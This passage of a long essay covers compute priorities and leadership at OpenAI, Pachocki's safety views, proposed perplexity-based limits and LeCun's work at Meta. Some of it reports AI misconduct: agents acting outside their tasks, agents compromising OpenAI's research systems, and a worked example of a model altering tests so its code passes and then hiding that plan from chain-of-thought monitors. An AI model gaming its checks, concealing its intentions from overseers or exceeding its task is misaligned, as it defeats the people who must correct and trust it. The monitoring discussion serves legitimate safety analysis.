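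Chen's flexible pools could also help, because a manager with 50 spare units could complete the test without persuading anyone to change the ranking. But the manager would have to believe in the idea, and a team outside the main research organisations may not have a manager with units to spare. Chen told Latent Space that even failed bets leave behind useful write-ups, which a team can't produce if it never runs its test.

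### How much compute goes to exploration

Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training "the actual artifact", meaning the model it releases. He thought most people would find this surprising.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 supports him. Denain and Wu noted that final training runs accounted for only about $500 million of the estimated $5 billion OpenAI spent on training and research compute. Epoch AI based the total on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure spread the cost over multiple years, so Epoch AI doubled it, assuming a two-year period.

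The result holds under quite different assumptions. The estimate for GPT-4.5 used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. Final runs would have reached half of the total only if those for OpenAI's other releases from that period had cost another $1.3 billion. The investor documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the rest of the year, but an ordinary forecasting error would not reverse the result.

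The share of the other $4.5 billion that paid for exploration is less clear. Chen described exploration as the search for the "next paradigm", but the $4.5 billion also covered routine research to prepare for the next model, such as testing a new mixture of data. Chen's claim is probably right, but it would be true even if exploration took only 11% of research compute, final runs took 10%, and preparation for the next model took the other 79%.

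### Jerry Tworek's case for continual learning

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees. He ran the team for reasoning models, which go through many intermediate steps before answering. He was in the core group behind o1 and o3, the models that established this approach at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

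Reasoning had itself been an unpopular bet. Pretraining followed by post-training was working well, and people at OpenAI asked why they should work on anything else. Chen credited Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to begin serious work on reasoning, and said it then took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it. Tworek had therefore seen a project that looked unlikely to work succeed with strong support from OpenAI's research leaders.

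He next wanted to work on continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning from new data without losing what it learned before. A language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. A user can give the model new information in a conversation, but this does not change the parameters, so the model will not have the information next time unless the software supplies it again. Further training is not an easy solution because it can overwrite old knowledge.

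Tworek said in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that current models lack a good way to update their knowledge after a failure, so a person working with one that fails can "get kind of hopeless pretty quickly". He thought this was one of the last big obstacles to AGI. People, he argued, have no separate learning mode and learn from whatever they do. He had once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, but it turned out to be less powerful than he had hoped. He was also interested in replacing the Transformer, the neural-network design that all the major labs use.

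People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff (*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, carried by The Irish Times). The requests ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, who disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising, according to people familiar with the dispute. Tworek announced his departure on 5 January 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He told his team that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

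Three months later, Pachocki discussed continual learning without mentioning Tworek. He agreed that it was the goal, but said he was "a little confused" by the new companies and researchers treating it as something the existing approach had neglected. In his view, language models had been capable of a form of it, called in-context learning, since OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which could pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. Larger models do this better, and reinforcement learning can train them to do it more efficiently. He expected further ideas to be needed, but thought scaling had produced the most progress so far.

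The two men therefore disagreed about whether a model can learn enough from its context, the text it can take into account at one time, or has to change its parameters as it works. Pachocki's approach builds on methods that already work and improve with scale, but the model must keep everything it has learned in its context. Chen told Latent Space that very long contexts are difficult and expensive to build, and that many coding products get around this by summarizing earlier work. A summary can leave out details that later matter. Chen also acknowledged that people naturally apply lessons from one task to the next, while AI researchers are still working on getting models to do so. But he doubted that continual learning was a separate breakthrough that the field had to wait for.

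A fair test would give both kinds of model the same compute and a long series of related tasks, then measure how much each improves from its mistakes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal was reasonable, because it is unclear whether Tworek proposed such a test or how much compute he asked for. A chief scientist's job includes turning down methods he thinks are inferior, and Tworek's own disappointment with reinforcement learning shows how hard it is to predict which methods will succeed. The problem is that Pachocki favoured a competing theory and also had a large say in whether Tworek's got a proper test.

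In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek complained not only about compute but also about rigid teams that make it hard to work across boundaries, and salaries so high that researchers avoid risks that might cost them their jobs. He thought all the major labs had these problems and were refining much the same technology. A different chief scientist might have approved his project but would not have removed the other pressures.

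### Ten employees and Chen's reply

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too few credits to validate their research. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One former senior employee said that working outside the company's main priorities felt like being "a second-class citizen".

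The report links three departures to this change, but only Tworek's clearly involved compute. Two people familiar with Andrea Vallone's exit said that Vallone, who led model policy research, had an "impossible" assignment to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. These complaints are serious, but they do not show that Pachocki and Chen ranked projects badly.

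Chen rejected the employees' account. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and pointed to hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

Taken literally, this claim is much stronger than Chen's earlier one about exploration. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Epoch AI put the research part at a projected $9 billion. Long-term research would have needed at least $8.3 billion of that $9 billion to get more than half of all compute, leaving very little for training the models OpenAI released. Chen may have meant a majority of research compute, which is far more plausible, although nobody outside OpenAI can check that either.

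On that reading, Chen and the ten employees could all be right. Chen was separating long-term research from short-term work, while many of the employees were separating language models from everything else. A five-year programme to build an automated researcher out of language models is long-term research, but it does not help someone who wants to try a different architecture. Chen's reply does not address the employees' most damaging point, that some teams received too little compute to find out whether their ideas worked. Neither side is impartial, since most of the employees were anonymous and some had left, while Chen was defending his own decisions.

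### The code red of December 2025

In early December 2025 Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He wanted it to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to individual users, according to AP. Two weeks earlier Google had released Gemini 3, which had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users.

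OpenAI has three levels of internal alert, yellow, orange and red, and had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality. The new memo declared a code red and delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. OpenAI planned to end the alert after eight weeks, in late January. It had declared code reds before, including in response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Chen said that leaders declare one when they want a "focusing effort on one particular topic".

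The alert came at an awkward time for Chen, whose Core Memory interview appeared the same week as Altman's memo. In the interview, recorded a few days after Gemini 3 came out, Chen warned against getting caught up in competition, because a small update might put a lab ahead for only a few weeks, while the next paradigm would matter far more. Altman could still change the whole company's priorities without waiting for the next review of the spreadsheet.

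It is less clear how much the code red took from research. The Wall Street Journal, in an article excerpted by Low (2025), described Altman as choosing between popularity with consumers and the company's "quest for research greatness". But the only work OpenAI is known to have delayed was on products, including some it had been counting on for revenue. GPT-5.2, released in mid-December, had been in development for months. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had provided extra resources for the launch. Some of those resources may have come from exploratory projects, though nobody has said so publicly.

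Tworek left in the middle of the eight weeks, but the code red may not have caused his departure. The Financial Times described refusals over several months, so the quarrel could easily have started before the alert, though the dates of his requests are unknown.

### Product pressure and scientific judgement

A lab can turn down a project because it needs the chips for customers or because its leaders think the method will not work. More revenue or weaker competitors would make it easier to fund a project rejected for lack of chips, but only new evidence is likely to persuade a chief scientist who thinks the method is wrong.

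OpenAI seems to have refused Tworek's project mainly for scientific reasons. People familiar with the dispute said so, and Pachocki gave a consistent technical argument after the code red was due to end. Commercial pressure probably still mattered, because a lab with spare chips can give some to an idea that its chief scientist doubts.

Product pressure seems to better explain the treatment of the video and image teams, whose work leaders considered less relevant to ChatGPT, but the explanation is incomplete because Sora was also a product. In December 2025, Disney agreed to bring its characters to OpenAI's products and invest $1 billion. OpenAI later began winding down both Sora and the Disney partnership, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). A lab that simply put products before research would have had reason to keep Sora, unless the app cost more to run than it could earn.

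OpenAI also had to fix a problem with pretraining. Google attributed part of Gemini 3's improvement to pretraining, which many in the industry had thought was nearly exhausted. Kahn and colleagues reported rumours that many of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models. Chen told Core Memory that he and Pachocki had spent the previous six months strengthening pretraining, so this effort began well before the code red. In August 2026 Altman admitted to "missteps" in product direction and "specifically on pretraining in research". Having fallen behind on a method central to its own roadmap, OpenAI had a good reason to move compute back to language models, even without pressure from ChatGPT's users.

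Pachocki said some of the adjustment was to products. After ChatGPT's success, he said, research had "increasingly decoupled from our short-term product strategies", and coding products had received less priority than the research behind them. Simo later told staff that the company could not afford to be "distracted by side quests" and had to succeed with business users, according to Futurism's *Code Crimson*, which cited the Journal. Pachocki described the new emphasis on coding as a decision to deploy what his researchers had already been building. He has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but his account fits the decision to drop Sora.

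He also gave a newer reason to favour the next model over distant projects. A research leader would normally avoid worrying too much about a model's immediate quality, he said, but OpenAI's researchers now use its models for so much of their work that a better model speeds up everything else. In June 2026 Chen went further, saying he expected models to start doing research on their own before long. He thought there was only a short time before then, and probably not many new bets left to make. If he is right, postponing an unusual idea does little harm, because AI systems will soon be able to test it, but if automated research takes longer than he expects, OpenAI will have neglected alternatives during the years when it most needed them.

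### The executive changes of summer 2026

Several senior executives left OpenAI within about a month in the summer of 2026, as it prepared for an expected stock-market listing. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Simo, Altman's deputy, left after a period of medical leave and remained as an adviser. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, also left. Dali Rajic, former president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, replaced Dresser. Others who left included the heads of ethics and safety.

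Greg Brockman, the co-founder whom the board had removed as a director in 2023, became more involved at every level of the company. He told reporters in July that he had been "very focused" on compute and building models the year before, and had since turned to the "compute-powered economy". A person familiar with the changes said Brockman was assembling a leadership team to overtake Anthropic among business customers.

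Pachocki and Chen stayed, and there is no public evidence that anyone took over their job of ranking projects. Most of the changes were in sales, operations and products, but they could still affect research because Brockman now represents the commercial side after a year working on compute and models. He is better able than a sales executive to question how Pachocki and Chen use their chips, though he may also be more willing to accept their reasons.

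## Jakub Pachocki's choices on safety and automated research

On 6 September 2026 Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about the dangers of AI. He called for "extreme caution" and wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He also disclosed that OpenAI concentrates on automating AI research, which it puts ahead of further gains in mathematics, and that it tries not to train its models' written reasoning directly, so that people can still learn something from reading it.

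### Why Pachocki thinks alignment is getting harder

Pachocki starts from the observation that AI has become more intelligent as labs have used larger computers, and he regards most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. Training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. He calls OpenAI's largest training runs experiments and admits that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

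Pachocki separates goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment is whether it keeps to broad principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike anything in its training. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers) followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. They had apparently learned a specific prohibition without the principle behind it.

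Labs mostly rely on two methods to teach models values, and Pachocki finds weaknesses in both. In the first, another AI system compares a model's actions with a written set of rules and rewards the model for following them. This works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covered. In the second, researchers use training data to give the model good habits of thought, but later training on very hard tasks can teach it to bend its principles to reach a goal.

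Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but he doubts that alignment will always improve faster than intelligence. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to find a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. For now, he thinks being able to check whether alignment has worked is arguably more important than the alignment methods.

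### The rule against training written reasoning

OpenAI mainly checks its models by monitoring the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Suppose a model has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model writes that it cannot find the fault and will alter the tests instead, and then does so. If the lab penalises the model for writing down this plan rather than for cheating, the model can earn its full reward by cheating without mentioning it. The reasoning will look better, but researchers will know less about what the model is doing.

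OpenAI therefore tries to train a model on the outcome and not on its reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its written reasoning. This approach cannot expose misconduct that a model can carry out without writing anything down.

This research rule also affected a product. In September 2024, four months after Pachocki became chief scientist, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The full chain of thought would have helped users check how the model had reached an answer. But if customers could read it, OpenAI would have been under pressure to train it to be polite, tidy and free of embarrassing remarks, which would have made it less useful to researchers as evidence. Pachocki says the company deliberately hid the reasoning to protect it from that pressure in the long term.

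OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, because competitors could have trained their own models on it, a practice called distillation. Pachocki calls this reason secondary and says monitoring was explicitly the bigger priority throughout development. Outsiders cannot confirm which reason mattered more, since both led to the same design. The continuing rule is better evidence of his priorities, because it gives up a possible way to improve the models and does nothing to stop competitors copying them. He writes that OpenAI has "strived to maintain" the rule, but does not claim that it has never broken it. Pachocki reports that this form of monitoring is becoming less reliable.

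### An AI research intern by September 2026

Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on the subject. He has chosen not to prioritise this because he considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

Pachocki notes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. Mathematics would have been a convenient target because a computer can check a formal proof, but he chose automated research, where the same imbalance could arise. Researchers can easily measure whether an automated researcher has made training more efficient, but they have no comparable test of whether a model will behave well in an unfamiliar situation. Automated research may therefore speed up capability work well before it helps much with alignment, even if OpenAI gives both the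 same priority.

Altman announced the schedule in October 2025. He expected OpenAI to have an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work by September 2026, and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). The automated researcher is also part of the first of three company priorities that Altman and Pachocki set out in a joint post. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which TechRadar used as a headline.

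In *Research acceleration* (2026), a companion document published on the same day as the essay, OpenAI said it had met the first target and was making strong progress towards the second. OpenAI used "research intern" to mean a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

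By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Until June, they had worked fewer hours in total than the humans. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless approach adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement. eWeek also pointed out that the ratio does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

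Other results in the document come closer to measuring useful work. Agents' success rates rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours where researchers could get help with technical problems. OpenAI's document mentions only one team that stopped, although others saw attendance fall.

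The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If writing code takes up half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and these decisions are much of a chief scientist's job.

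### Calling for a slowdown from the frontier

Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Yet he directs OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, which he calls "the only way to remain at the frontier".

In his essay, Pachocki acknowledges the conflict, saying he does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole, only that the current path leads there. He wants labs to strengthen alignment and monitoring while they continue, and to coordinate on slowing down when those measures fall behind. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. His tone had changed since the release of GPT-5.5 earlier in the year, when he told reporters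 that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. But he was already predicting "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", so he may have become more worried without changing his forecast much.

Pachocki bases his defence partly on how safety research has developed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, helped with alignment and was also key to building the first AI assistants. Monitoring a model's reasoning became possible only once reasoning models existed. A lab well behind the frontier might therefore be unable to study the problems that matter most. Pachocki also thinks society will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop dangerous agents in real time. He considers this the strongest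 argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, presented OpenAI's position as a plea for others to act. When Altman made a similar appeal in November, Landymore (2026) responded sarcastically in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, pretending to wish that somebody had the power to act. This criticism of Altman also applies to a chief scientist who helps choose which training runs go ahead. Landymore contrasted Altman's appeal with an announcement the same day by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no specific security incident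 had prompted the decision.

That example weakens Pachocki's defence because it shows that a leading lab can slow down somewhat without waiting for an agreement. His argument about safety research justifies staying close enough to the frontier to study its problems, but not going as fast as possible. Every other lab can also use his reasoning, and if each pursues recursive self-improvement because it expects its competitors to, they may all get there sooner than any of them considers wise. Pachocki is right that coordination would solve this better than one lab acting alone, but his research plan gives competitors a reason to keep going.

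On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls. Some other work resumed before the two weeks ended.

A second restriction shows that such measures may do little to slow a lab as a whole. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, OpenAI reported, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that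 the total dropped by only about 2%. The restriction could still have made the work safer, since the other models presumably posed less danger. But a lab that wants to slow its overall progress would have to limit the computing power given to other models too.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he does not specify any test result or level of risk that would require it to do so.

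### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November, Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures, even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test passage contains three tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

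Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and require safeguards before each increase. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew.

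Perplexity has an advantage over a simple limit on compute because labs keep finding ways to train better models on the same number of chips, and a compute limit would miss these gains. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

However, the measure covers only pretraining, so it misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years, including the reasoning models that Pachocki had championed. Pretraining has since improved quickly, with a large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2,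 so a limit might have more effect now.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His first point was that a limit on loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which he illustrated with OpenAI's models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability measure that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

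Kaplan also thought labs could easily cheat, since a change in training can worsen the loss without making the finished model weaker. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

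Comparing labs is difficult even if everyone is honest, because they divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the passage a probability of 1/64. If another lab's model gave it the same probability but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, or 2, although it had predicted the passage no better. Each lab also tests on its own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. Labs could avoid both problems by testing on the same hidden text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters, though they would have to agree on who keeps the text.

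In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because labs would shift people and chips to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

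Despite these objections, the two scientists' positions overlap. Pachocki had proposed loss alongside other measurements. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan wants to keep loss and add three more: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Limiting the finished model's capability would remove much of the reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning. Pachocki and Kaplan have not agreed on the threshold at which a lab must stop, or on who would check that it had stopped.

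### Who can stop a release or a training run

OpenAI's September document says that "people" decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, without specifying which people. The most detailed public answer is in the April 2025 revision of the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework gives the chief scientist no separate vote or veto.

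Pachocki and Altman were both members of the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. That September, the company turned it into an independent committee of directors that included neither of them, and said the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The change made the committee more independent of the people whose work it reviews, but it also had to rely on them more for information.

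In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The committee stayed with the nonprofit that controls the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee kept the power to halt a release.

Its power over training is less explicit. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "critical" level of danger. OpenAI cited this level when it restricted Astra in August 2026. The board could presumably overturn a decision to continue a run, but part-time directors would first have to learn of the problem. OpenAI has not said who ordered the pause in July or whether the committee took part.

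Halting a release would also be easier to enforce than dismissing a chief executive. The directors who removed Altman in 2023 lost because staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft, but few employees would resign over a model released a month late. A long halt to training could be harder to enforce if it threatened the company's revenue or competitive position.

OpenAI did not give Pachocki the board seat that Sutskever had held, so his influence comes earlier in the process. He helps choose the tests for dangerous abilities, and when he and Chen rank projects, they could withhold chips from a training run, though Altman could overrule them. If Pachocki and Chen wanted to continue a run that others thought unsafe, it would be up to Altman or the board to stop it.

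## Meta, from Yann LeCun's open laboratory to a product-led one

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for almost eight years. His influence came from his scientific reputation and from the laboratory he had founded, which he ran for only its first four years. He had neither a board seat like Sutskever's nor a role like Pachocki's in ranking the company's projects.

### A laboratory that published its work

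Facebook, now Meta, hired LeCun in December 2013 as founding director of FAIR, its AI research laboratory. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) traces his career from AT&T's Bell Labs, where he developed convolutional neural networks, which computers use to recognise images. NCR built his system for reading handwritten digits into its cheque-reading machines, which at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States.

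LeCun kept his professorship at New York University and organised FAIR much like a university department. Researchers largely chose their own problems, published their results and gave away their code. Facebook made its money from advertising, so it lost little when a competitor copied a FAIR paper. Openness also let the company hire academics who would have refused to work in secret, and outsiders tested and improved what FAIR built. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks that FAIR released in early 2017, became the standard tool of AI researchers, including those at rival labs.

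Meta did not require FAIR's researchers to make anything the company needed, or its product teams to use what FAIR made. Xerox had found the same weakness at its Palo Alto lab.

In January 2018 LeCun gave up the directorship and became chief AI scientist. Jérôme Pesenti, who had worked on IBM's Watson, took charge of Meta's AI organisation, including FAIR. Joelle Pineau later led the laboratory until 2025. The change freed LeCun to do research but ended his line authority. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he had been an adviser for almost five years.

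### Why LeCun rejects language models

LeCun calls large language models a "dead end" on the road to superintelligence. He has several arguments for this, and some could be wrong without undermining the others.

One is about accumulated mistakes. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance of a sound answer is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of tokens, or 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% for 10,000.

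He also thinks text is a poor record of the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, has received roughly 115 trillion bytes. A model trained on 30 trillion three-byte tokens has received about 90 trillion bytes. The child has therefore taken in as much data as a very large model, and most of it concerned how objects move and what happens when someone pushes, drops or hides them, which people seldom write down.

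His third argument is that a language model has no separate part for planning, which would predict the results of different actions and compare them before choosing one. A person deciding how to move a sofa through a door, by contrast, imagines a few ways of turning it and rejects those that would get it stuck.

He calls the missing part a world model. It takes an estimate of the present situation and a proposed action, and predicts the situation that would follow. A system with a good world model could simulate many sequences of actions and carry out the one predicted to end closest to its goal.

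### How V-JEPA learns from video

Training a model to predict every pixel of a video is wasteful. In a film of a car driving past a tree, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a model trained to do so will use much of its capacity on the leaves. V-JEPA, which LeCun and his colleagues at FAIR released in February 2024, predicts a summary of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels.

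During training, the software cuts a short video clip into small patches and hides large blocks of them. The blocks cover the same part of every frame, so the model cannot fill a gap by copying from a neighbouring frame. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers that describe their content. A second network, the predictor, uses those numbers and the positions of the hidden patches to predict the hidden patches' descriptions. Another copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to produce the descriptions used for comparison. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the average difference between the two sets of descriptions.

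If the model gave every patch of every clip the same description, the difference would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the checking copy's parameters follow a slow average of the main encoder's instead of being adjusted directly by training. In practice this keeps the descriptions informative, although researchers have no complete theory of why.

This first version could describe a scene but did not account for actions. V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, added that ability. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to learn how a scene changes when the arm moves. A robot in an unfamiliar laboratory could then plan its own movements from a picture of the desired result. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. That is impressive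 for 62 hours of robot data, though the tasks were short and simple.

### What language models have done since

The argument from accumulated mistakes has held up worst, because it depends on mistakes being permanent, and reasoning models learn to check their work and backtrack. If a model makes one ruinous mistake per 1,000 tokens but catches 99% of such mistakes, the effective rate falls to one in 100,000, and the chance that a 10,000-token answer is sound rises from 0.0045% to about 90%.

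LeCun also made a prediction that failed quickly. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought no text explained this, and that even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year or so. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he supposed, even if indirectly.

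In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and language models have since proved results that professional mathematicians had left open. This work requires long chains of steps, and one uncorrected error can make the result wrong.

Some of the evidence comes from LeCun's former employer. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's announcement of a model released that October, compares the company's models on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version, did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, would have predicted. Meta says this is because the new model has a larger and stronger base, which helps what it learns in later training carry over to other tasks. If so, scaling improves the ability to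 handle unfamiliar work, as LeCun's critics have long maintained. But Meta chose the tasks, and the untargeted ones may still resemble something in the enormous collection of text used earlier in training.

LeCun's argument about data is harder to settle. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a count of raw bytes exaggerates how much a child learns from them, and people born blind still grow up intelligent. He replies that this redundancy is what lets a system learn without a teacher. Language models still need far more text than any person reads, and their greatest successes are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The term "language model" has also become looser, since today's models train on images and video and practise tasks by trial and error. LeCun may be right that matching human ability in the physical world requires a different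 design, but calling language models a "dead end" would still be too strong if they can do enough of the research to help find that design.

### How product teams took over the language models

FAIR produced one important language model, Llama, which its researchers released in February 2023. Within days, Zuckerberg announced a separate product group for generative AI under Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and that group took over the later Llama models. More than half of the researchers who wrote the original Llama paper left Meta within months of its publication, according to Smith.

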